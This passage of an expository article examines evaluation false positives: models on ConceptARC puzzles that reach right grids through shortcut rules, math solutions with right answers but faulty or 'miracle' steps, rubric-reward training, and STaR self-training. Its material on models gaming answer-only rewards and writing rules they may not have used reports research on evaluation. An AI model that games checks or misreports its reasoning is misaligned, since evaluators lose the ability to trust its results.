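| blue, green, orange | 1, 3, 7 | green | green |
| orange, green, blue | 7, 3, 1 | green | green |
| green, blue, orange | 3, 1, 7 | blue | green |

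Only the third line separates the rules. If none of the demonstrations or test grids is like it, a final-answer check passes both.

### How people graded the rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model had one attempt per test grid and had to return a written rule and an output grid. It received the puzzles once as digits and once as images. In the main comparison, the models had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. The researchers took the human rules from unpublished data from the 2023 study, whose participants had seen the puzzles as images.

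The graders sorted the rules into three classes. A puzzle in which the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects produced one of each:

- Claude wrote the intended rule, which the paper calls "correct-intended".
- Gemini sorted the shapes by size, used the colour digits to break ties, and removed the first two. This fits every demonstration but ignores position, so it is "correct-unintended", or a shortcut. Gemini's output grid was wrong.
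- o3 removed all the smallest shapes. This doesn't fit all the demonstrations, so the rule is "incorrect".

One member of the team graded each rule, a second reviewed the grade, and the group discussed disagreements. To test how reliable the grades were, four people independently graded the same 192 rules. On average, two graders agreed on 84.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. A different grader would have changed roughly one label in seven, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

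### Right grids with other rules

The paper gives percentages, from which the counts in this table follow.

| Model | Input | Right grids (of 480) | Intended rule | Shortcut | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 363 | 264 | 76 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 290 | 210 | 57 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 264 | 212 | 25 | 24 | 3 |
| o3 | image | 140 | 98 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
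| Claude Sonnet 4 | image | 33 | 19 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | image | 28 | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

With text input, 27% of o3's correct grids came with a shortcut or an incorrect rule, as did 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's. The figure for people was 7%, or 9% excluding the fifth of their rules that the graders could not classify. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because people saw colours instead of digits, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw digits.

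Whether a correct grid accompanied by a shortcut rule is a false positive depends on what makes a rule wrong. Beger and colleagues do not consider shortcuts incorrect. A few demonstrations can never exclude every rule but one, so designers of such puzzles have to rely on what people find natural. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) state this explicitly for *ARCANA*, a similar set of puzzles, where the correct rule is the one that fits the demonstrations and that people find most natural and easiest to think of. False positives make up 8% of the three models' correct text grids if only rules that contradict a demonstration count as wrong, and 25% if shortcuts count as well.

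Shortcuts are worth counting because many of them would fail on a slightly different puzzle. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works for all the demonstrations and all three test grids because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, so even checking all three answers would not reveal the shortcut. It would fail if a thin cross lay on top of a solid square. With text input, shortcuts made up 71% of the models' correct rules for puzzles about overlapping shapes, compared with 30% on average across the concepts.

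Other shortcuts give correct answers by luck. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a cyan line at the top and a cyan line on the right. The model o3 chose between them based on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell, a rule that is right about half the time.

o3 wrote a shortcut or an incorrect rule in 202 of its text attempts, and the grid was right in 99 of these (49%). If only the intended rule counts as sound, then c0 in the soundness formula, the chance that an unsound solution passes, is 0.49, about as high as for a yes/no question. If shortcuts also count as sound, c0 is 0.35.

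### Wrong grids with the intended rule

| Model | Input | Wrong grids (of 480) | Intended rule | Shortcut | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 117 | 11 | 61 | 42 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 190 | 11 | 48 | 124 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 216 | 64 | 45 | 78 | 29 |
| o3 | image | 340 | 94 | 62 | 156 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | image | 447 | 50 | 12 | 319 | 66 |
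| Gemini 2.5 Pro | image | 452 | 91 | 26 | 322 | 13 |

There is no human row, because the 2023 study asked people for a rule only after they had solved the puzzle.

With text input, 9% of o3's wrong grids came with the intended rule, compared with 6% of Gemini's and 30% of Claude's. Formatting accounts for some of Claude's cases. About 20 of its wrong grids had the right contents but used a format that the ARC scoring rules reject, such as one with commas or brackets.

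When given images, the models wrote the intended rule 374 times but got the grid wrong in 235 of those cases. A developer who filtered these solutions by their final answers would discard 63% of the intended rules. Most of the trouble was in reading and drawing the grids, where the models misjudged dimensions, placed objects slightly off or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49% of o3's image attempts, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. With Python, o3 got 29.2% of the image grids right, compared with 5.6% without it, probably because Python let it analyse the images with software.

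For more than half of o3's wrong text grids, the written rule was a shortcut that fitted everything the model had been shown and failed only on the test grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found far fewer such cases on the original ARC puzzles. They had a language model edit each puzzle's correct program to reproduce wrong grids, and kept every version that matched a wrong grid exactly. Among the errors they could reproduce, the program also fitted all the demonstrations for 1.7% of errors by people and 6.7% of errors by Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. But they searched only programs a few edits away from the intended one, so they probably missed rules about colour digits.

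### Stating a rule and applying it

Researchers had already noticed that models can state rules they cannot apply. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 infer rules from examples, then had both an ordinary program and GPT-4 apply those rules to new examples. One dataset, MiniSCAN, uses invented words. If "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" means "three times", then "siun mcneilt" means BLUE BLUE BLUE. Using GPT-4's rules, the program got all ten new examples right in 85% of the tasks. GPT-4 did so in none, although it got 68% of the individual examples right. On the List Functions tasks, which Zhu and colleagues also used, the program fully solved 61% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 50%.

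Later models are better at producing the right grid once they have stated the right rule, at least when the puzzles are given as text. When o3 wrote the intended rule for a ConceptARC puzzle given as text, its grid was wrong only 4% of the time.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 original ARC puzzles. The models had to write each rule as a Python program, which removes most of the judgement from grading because a computer can run the program on hundreds of grids. In four further tests, they had to say whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work out an input from an output. The models drew between 63% and 89% of the ordinary test grids correctly, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Part of the drop is inevitable,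 since a model has more chances to fail on five tests than on one. But on at least one puzzle, GPT-5.4 drew the right grid and failed all five other tests.

*PotARCin* also compares the models' programs with their other responses. When the program was correct and the other response was wrong, the two agreed in only 21% of cases. A wrong response can hardly agree with a correct program, so low agreement is to be expected, though the paper treats it as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. Each test also ran in a fresh context, so the model could not see the program it had written and may have inferred a different rule the second time. Beger and colleagues found a lot of this kind of variation in the 2025 study when they ran each model three times on 48 ConceptARC test grids. The rules got the same grade in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time, although the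 overall percentages were stable.

### Did the model use the rule it wrote?

The two tables are about written rules, but a model may have used a different rule to draw the grid. To check this, one member of Beger and colleagues' team judged whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and the group discussed unclear cases. They left out unusable grids and rules that were missing or too vague. The rule and the grid matched in 92% to 98% of text attempts and 94% to 97% of image attempts, depending on the model.

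The graders must have been lenient in counting mismatches. Applying the intended rule correctly always gives the right grid, so an intended rule with a wrong grid is, strictly speaking, a mismatch. o3 produced 94 of these in its 480 image attempts (about 20%), but its reported mismatch rate for images is under 3%. Even if some of the 94 grids were unusable, the graders evidently didn't count errors that they attributed to misreading the image.

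A bigger problem is that a match only shows that the rule could have produced the grid. Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit matches a green cell, but so does the rule about the middle cell. If Claude had taken the middle cell and then written down the rule about the second-smallest digit, the check would have missed it. Every right grid has this problem, because the intended rule always matches it too. Wrong grids are also ambiguous. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each wrong grid they could reproduce, and at least four for a quarter of them.

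The check is more informative when a model writes an unusual rule and draws the wrong grid that follows from it. The intended rule would have produced a different grid, so the model probably did not use it. Most of o3's wrong text grids are of this kind, which makes it more plausible that o3 also used the shortcuts written beside its correct grids. But this is still an inference, because the models wrote both the rule and the grid after reasoning that the graders did not assess. Experiments that change or cut short the reasoning, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, test the connection more directly.

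Beger and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on written rules. They replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3, and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. A rule about the middle cell still works after this change, but a rule about the second-smallest digit no longer makes sense. Over two runs, accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. Some of the right answers therefore seem to have depended on the digits. However, the model may also find grids of unfamiliar symbols harder to read, and the experiment cannot identify which answers relied on a shortcut.

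### Ten test grids per puzzle

A more direct way to expose a shortcut is to add test grids on which it fails. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. The program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as "recolour everything inside the rectangle". They produced 1,600 puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test grids each, reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Models may have been trained on the original puzzles but cannot have been trained on the new ones.

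Mondorf and colleagues studied eight open-weight language models, including Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B. They did not ask the models for written rules, so they could not repeat the comparison of rules with grids. It is still unknown how often newer models get ConceptARC grids right with a shortcut, but the ten test grids give some indirect evidence.

Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten test grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. Only about 37% of its right answers therefore came from puzzles it solved completely, so a right answer to one test grid usually did not mean that the model could solve the other nine.

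These failures don't all come from wrong rules. A model that always found the intended rule but had a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten right on only 35% of the puzzles. If each of Qwen3.5-27B's answers had an independent 63% chance of being right, it would have solved all ten grids on about 1% of the puzzles. It solved all ten on 23%, so it probably had a working rule for many of them.

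Mondorf and colleagues also looked for traces of the rules inside the models. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar internal representations. A puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to represent what kind of change a puzzle requires, but the researchers have not shown that it uses this information to draw the grid.

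Finally, they trained a small image model on the puzzles from scratch to test whether more demonstrations would help. It solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and on 58% when given 24. That was more than any of the language models, which had seen only three. Extra demonstrations give any model more to learn from, but they also rule out shortcuts that fit only the first three.

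## Mathematics solutions with right answers and faulty steps

A ConceptARC rule usually fits in a sentence or two, so a grader can compare it with the intended one. A solution to a competition mathematics problem can run to dozens of lines, and one faulty line makes it unsound. In 2025, three teams had people read such solutions step by step and counted how many of those with right answers contained a fault. The share ranged from 16% for one small model to 50% for two larger ones. On the hardest problems, every solution with a right answer had faulty reasoning.

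### Three readings of right answers

Wang and colleagues tested two families of open models from 2024, the general-purpose Llama 3 and the mathematics-focused Qwen2.5-Math. The problems came from MATH (high-school competition questions), the AIME papers of 2022 to 2024, and Omni-MATH (olympiad-level questions). In the main experiments, a model wrote up to 256 solutions to each problem, a scoring model picked one, and people read that solution.

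On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct got 25 of 90 answers right, but 4 of the 25 (16%) were false positives, meaning right answers with faulty steps. A related model, trained by rewarding right final answers, got 27 right, but 7 of those (26%) were false positives. Counting only sound solutions, the first model solved 21 problems and the second solved 20. The general-purpose models had higher false positive rates on AIME. Even Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mostly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

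*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained with a reward only for right final answers. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems from four collections. Four annotators with undergraduate degrees and substantial training in advanced mathematics, who could use search engines and large models, found faults in 152 of 403 solutions with right answers (38%).

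Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models from early 2025, in a dataset called MathOlympiadEval. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. Graduate students with competition experience graded the solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different experts. On the 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of these had sound reasoning. The other 59 (50%) were false positives.

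The last two studies also give results by source. The first four rows of the table combine results from the model described above and a second version of it that was trained with rewards for sound reasoning.

| Study | Source of problems | Right answers | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curing "Miracle Steps"* | MATH | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| | AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| | AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
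| | OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |
| Guo and colleagues | OpenMathReasoning | 52 | 22 | 42% |
| | China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 24 | 46% |
| | International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 13 | 13 | 100% |

OpenMathReasoning is a dataset that Nvidia published for training models. *Right Is Not Enough* found sound reasoning in 57.7% of the dataset's sampled solutions with right answers and flaws in 42%. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 57.7% as the flawed share.

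Harder collections generally have more false positives, as the probability formula predicts, though AIME is harder than AMC and has a slightly lower rate. In the IMO row, every right answer was a false positive because the models produced no sound solutions to those problems. This happened even though the IMO answers were harder to get by luck, with unsound solutions reaching the right answer less often (13 of 31) than on OpenMathReasoning (22 of 26). An IMO question may ask for all functions with some property. A solver can often find one by trying simple candidates, but the hard part is proving that there are no others.

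### Six kinds of fault

The annotators sorted the faults in the Qwen3-4B solutions into six types. A language model drafted the list of types, and the annotators revised it as they read.

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
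| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

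Some faulty solutions reach the right answer by coincidence because of the form of the question. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so a problem about a probability often asks for the sum of the numerator and the denominator. In one example, the true probability is 7/22 and a solver wrongly gets 9/20, but both fractions give the answer 29.

In one problem, each round has three operations: reflect a point in the x-axis, move it up by 2, then reflect it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model correctly worked out how to undo each operation, but it counted each undone operation as a whole round, so it stopped after undoing only two rounds. Its answer was still right because two rounds always return a point to where it was, and so six do too. With five rounds instead of six, the same mistake would have given a wrong answer.

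Wang and colleagues sorted faulty steps into four types: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. Logical errors were the most common. Guo and colleagues found logical fallacies in 60% of the flawed solutions they examined and guessing in 34%. Calculation errors make up a small share of the faults.

### Jumps to the right answer

A miracle step is the hardest of these faults to explain. In one case, the model set up a completely wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and then wrote the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. In another, it had to find a pair of functions and failed twice. It then wrote f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, checked only n = 1, and stated that they worked for every n.

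Llama-3.1-70B made a similar jump on an AIME problem about pairs of subsets of {1, 2, …, n} that have the same size. Sₙ is the number of elements the two subsets share, summed over all such pairs. The ratio of S₂₀₂₂ to S₂₀₂₁ is written as a fraction p/q in lowest terms, and the problem asks for the remainder when p + q is divided by 1,000. The model wrote seven steps with headings, each describing a calculation ("Simplify the formula for Sₙ") without performing it, and then gave 245.

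That is correct, but a derivation needs a formula. Each of the n elements belongs to both subsets in C(2n − 2, n − 1) pairs, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so

Sₙ = n · C(2n − 2, n − 1)

The ratio then simplifies to 16,341,804 / 4,084,441. The two parts add up to 20,426,245, which leaves 245.

*Curing "Miracle Steps"* tests the hypothesis that the model remembered such answers from its training data. The test forbade the model to write any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers to each question. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the questions, depending on the question set. The figure was 83% for questions on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for questions with other kinds of false positive.

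The result fits the suspicion but is weak evidence for it. If the 83% refers to the 21 miracle steps in the table, four fewer hits would have erased the difference. Many answers are small whole numbers, so a list of 64 candidates could also include the right one by chance, and a model can work out an easy answer without writing anything down. The experiment shows that the model could often reach the answer without written steps, but not whether it remembered the answer or calculated it. The researchers describe the link as a correlation.

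### Is a missing step a wrong step?

Many of these faults are omissions rather than false statements. Someone who divides by x without mentioning that x is not zero may know that it isn't. If we exclude neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors, and assume that the faults in the table are typical of all 152 false positives, the rate for Qwen3-4B drops from 38% to about 24%.

An omitted step can hide a wrong rule. Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0. If the problem says that x is positive, the answer is still right, but the text doesn't show whether the solver checked that x is not 0 or believes that one may always divide. The difference appears only on another problem, such as one where x can be 0.

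Sometimes the omitted part is most of what the question asked for. One problem concerns quadratics ax² + bx + c that stay between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1, and asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed that the quadratic takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at 0, ½ and 1. This gave 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17, and the model checked that this quadratic stays within bounds. That proves 17 is possible, but not that nothing larger is. The missing argument is short. If f is the quadratic, then

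a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½)
b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1)
c = f(0)

Since each value of f lies between −1 and 1, |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1, so their sum cannot exceed 17. A good mathematician could add this argument in a minute, but the model's solution shows no sign of it. Wang and colleagues counted the unjustified assumption as a logical error.

Graders have to decide in advance which gaps they will accept. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines on which omissions to allow and told the models to give full solutions. Their 13 judges had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. On 112 problems from competitions held in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got similar shares of the final answers right. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8%, while o3's fell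 by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these drops, because the problems were so new.

Two judges who graded the same proof agreed in 90.4% of cases, so each was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Gemini's 8% is therefore not far above the judges' error rate, while o3's 30% is well above it.

Part of such a gap may come from the presentation. Reasoning models usually work through a problem at length in private, then write a shorter solution for the reader. The annotators of the Qwen3-4B solutions also read some by o4-mini and found them so terse that they were hard to assess. Wang and colleagues looked at a reasoning model whose working was visible and found that many of its final write-ups left out critical details. In 2 of 69 solutions with right answers, the write-up contained errors although the working was correct. A grader who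 sees only the write-up counts these as false positives.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Strictness varies even within a study. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors, but one of the paper's examples of a false positive is a solution that gives the sum of ∛4, ∛2 and 1 as 3.318. The true value is about 3.847, but only the whole-number part mattered, which is 3 in both cases. The annotators of the Qwen3-4B solutions had an explicit category for such errors and counted them all. They also read unselected solutions, while Wang and colleagues' annotators read solutions picked by a scoring model. Both differences probably help explain why the AIME rates are 16% and 26% in one study and 41% in the other, although the models were different too.

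Using a model instead of people to judge the steps can raise or lower the measured rate of faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to look for errors, logical flaws and "imprecise points", flagged 185 of Qwen3-4B's 403 right answers, while people had found faults in 152. Across both versions of Qwen3-4B, people disagreed with 24% of Gemini's flags. The paper describes such mistaken flags as very few, which does not fit its own counts.

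In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses solutions by real students, a Gemini judge was too lenient. One student wrote a set of equations and then the correct area of a figure, leaving out the algebra in between. The judge gave 14 marks out of 14 on the grounds that the student had solved the equations "implicitly", while the expert gave 9. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes the same pattern in university-level proofs, where human graders penalised unstated assumptions and circular arguments that model judges accepted.

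### What repeated sampling adds

Developers often have a model write many solutions to a problem. A common measure, pass@N, counts the problem as solved if at least one of N solutions has the right answer. This gives lucky answers more chances as well. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem soundly, but 2% of its attempts reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The chance of at least one right answer is

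1 − 0.98^N

which is 73% for 64 attempts and 99% for 256. The measured score approaches that of a model that can solve the problem, while the chance of a sound solution remains zero.

Wang and colleagues compared the measured accuracy with the accuracy after removing false positives. They tried several ways of choosing among many solutions, including searches that score each step and continue only from the promising ones. Both accuracies generally rose with the number of samples, so more sampling helps to find sound solutions. But the gap between them persisted with every method, so more samples did not make a right answer a more reliable sign of sound reasoning.

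The effect on pass@N was larger. In practice, a developer has to pick one of the N solutions, such as the one a scoring model rates highest. With Qwen2.5-Math-72B on AIME, pass@N was far above the accuracy of the picked solutions, which would normally suggest that a better scoring model could find many more right ones. The difference was much smaller after the researchers removed the false positives, so much of the apparent room for improvement consisted of right answers reached through faulty steps.

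The Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers shows the same problem at a larger scale. With 1,024 samples per problem, it reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, but Gemini approved at least one solution for only 26.7%. The approved share stopped rising at around 64 samples.

Even 26.7% may be too high, because Gemini approved 8 of the 152 solutions that people had faulted. If a problem had 50 solutions with right answers but faulty steps, and each independently had that same chance of approval, Gemini would approve at least one of them 93% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, since solutions to the same problem often share a fault.

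### Rewarding solutions against a rubric

*Curing "Miracle Steps"* proposes rewarding the reasoning during training. Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubric has to accept any valid method, so it gives marks for what a solution must establish, such as a complete set of conditions. A small model trained to imitate Gemini's marking then scores each solution against the rubric from 0 to 10. This score replaces the reward for a right final answer.

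The scores are informative but far from perfect. False positives made up 98% of the solutions with a score of 0 and 18% of those with full marks.

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same set of about 9,000 problems, one with each reward. The human labels allow a direct comparison.

| Reward in training | Right answers | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
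| Rubric score | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

The rubric-trained model produced 53 more sound solutions and the same number of faulty ones. With 1,024 samples on AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one approved solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This gain is much larger, but Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the solutions, so a weakness in its marking could affect both.

The paper also reports that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. That count comes from Gemini and excludes solutions that Gemini gave full marks. The rubric-trained model had learned to earn high marks, so this probably excluded more of its solutions than the other model's, which would make the drop look larger.

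Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, partly because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions and checked its work more. On the problem with the reflected point, the model proved that two rounds return the point to its start and correctly concluded that six do as well. It then checked the answer round by round and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Although the main argument is sound, the study counts this solution as a false positive, the same label it gives the solution that confused operations with rounds.

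### Looking for the faulty step

Guo and colleagues proposed ParaStepVerifier, a tool for finding faults in solutions. It splits a solution into steps and asks a language model, separately for each step, whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The prompt includes the whole solution and a list of typical faults, such as guessing and circular reasoning. If the model rejects any step, the tool rejects the solution.

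The researchers measured ParaStepVerifier's success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the tool flags. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.9 out of 100 when it judged whole solutions and 83.4 with ParaStepVerifier. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 on whole solutions, at almost ten times the cost. But Flash reached 82.8 on whole solutions when its prompt included the list of faults, so the list accounts for nearly all of Flash's gain. Splitting the solution helped QwQ-32B more than it helped Flash. QwQ-32B scored 52.9 on whole solutions, 66.7 when the list was added, and 74.3 when the solution was also split.

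These scores are inflated because most solutions in the dataset are flawed. A program that rejected everything would score about 75 on the problems with definite answers. The OpenMathReasoning problems are a fairer test, with 26 flawed solutions and 30 sound ones. Flash's score of 75.9 there implies that ParaStepVerifier caught 22 of the flawed solutions but also rejected 10 of the sound ones. The test also checks only whether the tool rejects a flawed solution, so the tool could have identified the wrong step as the error and still received credit.

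### Models of 2026

None of these rates describes current models. *Curing "Miracle Steps"* also tested GPT-5 in September 2025, and people found faulty reasoning behind 4 of its 29 right answers (14%), compared with 12 of 25 (48%) for o4-mini. The test used 32 problems chosen because Qwen3-4B had only ever solved them with faulty reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 models with newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of at most 9 billion parameters. The problems came from AIME 2026, in three languages, and from a Turkish olympiad held in May 2026. A model judge approved 62% of the Qwen2.5 models' solutions with right answers and 95% of the newer models'. With 64 samples per problem, requiring the judge's approval lowered the Qwen2.5 models' scores by 19.7 points and the newer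 models' by 4.1.

The judge may have missed faults in the solutions it approved. To test this, Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of each of 720 solutions with right answers. Three model judges, including the one behind these figures, approved the altered solutions about as often as the originals. The newer models may well reason better, but the judge's 95% approval rate does not mean that 95% of their solutions are sound.

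Results on proofs are better evidence for the strongest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gets 97% of AIME answers right and that leading models do well in difficult proof contests, including the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for which people reviewed the grades. Models that can prove results at this level should have fewer false positives than those of 2025, but they may not write valid proofs when only the answer counts. The panel in *Reasoning Jury* found defects in solutions to AIME 2026 that had right answers, which suggests that false positives have not disappeared.

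## Training a model on its own correctly answered solutions: STaR

A faulty solution with a right answer can do more harm once a model learns from it. Wang and colleagues warned that a model trained on its own solutions may seem to be learning correct reasoning when it is only learning to reach right answers through flawed steps. Training a model on its own solutions goes back to *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). At the time, worked solutions were scarce because people had to write them, while questions with known answers were plentiful.

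### The loop

STaR needs a language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a solution to every question.
2. A program keeps the solutions with the right final answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller set.

The new model then writes the next batch of solutions, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Each round fine-tunes the original model rather than the latest one, to avoid overfitting. Nobody checks the steps. Zelikman and colleagues assume only that solutions with right answers are better than those with wrong ones, which is safer than assuming that every solution with a right answer is sound.

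The loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. STaR therefore has a second way to produce training examples, called rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, STaR marks the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and has the model write a justification. If the justification ends in that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

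The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on addition, five-option questions from CommonsenseQA, and school word problems from GSM8K.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR, own solutions only | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with justifications | 72.5% | 10.7% |

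On CommonsenseQA, STaR came within half a point of GPT-3, a model thirty times larger that was trained on the answers alone. On addition, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without reasoning. Justifications sped up early progress on addition, with accuracy on two-digit sums rising from under 1% to 32% in one round. They helped little on GSM8K, where the final model had learned from fewer than a third of the training questions.

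### Bad reasoning in the training set

How much bad reasoning passes a filter for correct answers depends on the task. In arithmetic, Zelikman and colleagues found that wrong working almost always led to a wrong sum, though less reliably when the model had seen the answer. On CommonsenseQA, a random choice is right 20% of the time, and a choice based on simple word associations is right about 30% of the time.

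The appendix lists bad arguments that ended in right answers. When asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". Other solutions restated the question or assumed the answer. On GSM8K, most correct solutions with far fewer steps than the reference reached the right answer by accident, although a few were valid shortcuts.

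The researchers also tried to get more training data by sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning behind them, and the resulting models were worse. The written working also drifted into nonsense. The paper gives yes/no questions as a case where the method yields many poor solutions, and does not resolve how to filter them.

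There is some evidence that the reasoning improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked the model's explanations from before and after training, on questions it had answered correctly both times. They were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. But they judged how well an explanation justified the answer, which is a looser test than checking each step.

### What repeated filtering does

One pass through the answer check multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by c1/c0, the pass rate of sound solutions divided by that of unsound ones. Suppose that training then makes the model write sound and unsound solutions in exactly the proportions of the filtered set. The next round multiplies the odds again, so after n rounds

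odds of soundness = starting odds × (c1/c0)ⁿ

In the table, 10% of the model's solutions are sound at the start, and c1 = 0.95. Each figure is the share of its solutions that are sound after that round of training, before the next check.

| Case | c0 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hard to guess | 0.1 | 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Yes/no question | 0.5 | 10% | 17% | 29% | 43% |
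| Answer supplied | 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

In the top row, training with a crude check makes a poor solver good in two rounds. In the bottom row, c0 is close to c1 because almost any argument can end in an answer given in the prompt, so the filter barely separates sound solutions from unsound ones. It would take 41 rounds for half of the solutions to be sound.

The calculation assumes that both pass rates stay fixed, the model imitates its training set perfectly, and the problems never change. If the developer moves on to harder problems, the share of sound solutions drops and the process starts again from that lower share.

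The assumption of fixed rates is the most doubtful, because the filter also selects among unsound solutions. Suppose that 10% of solutions are sound, 10% use a wrong rule that reaches the right answer just as often, and 80% are guesses that are right one time in ten. "Father's daughter is brother" would be such a rule if the questions always continued to a shared relative. After one round, 35% of solutions are sound, 35% use the wrong rule and 30% are guesses. After two, the shares are 48%, 48% and 4%. Further rounds remove the remaining guesses but leave the wrong rule in half of the solutions. Over the three checks, c0, the share of unsound solutions that reach the right answer, rises from 0.19 to 0.56 and then to 0.88.

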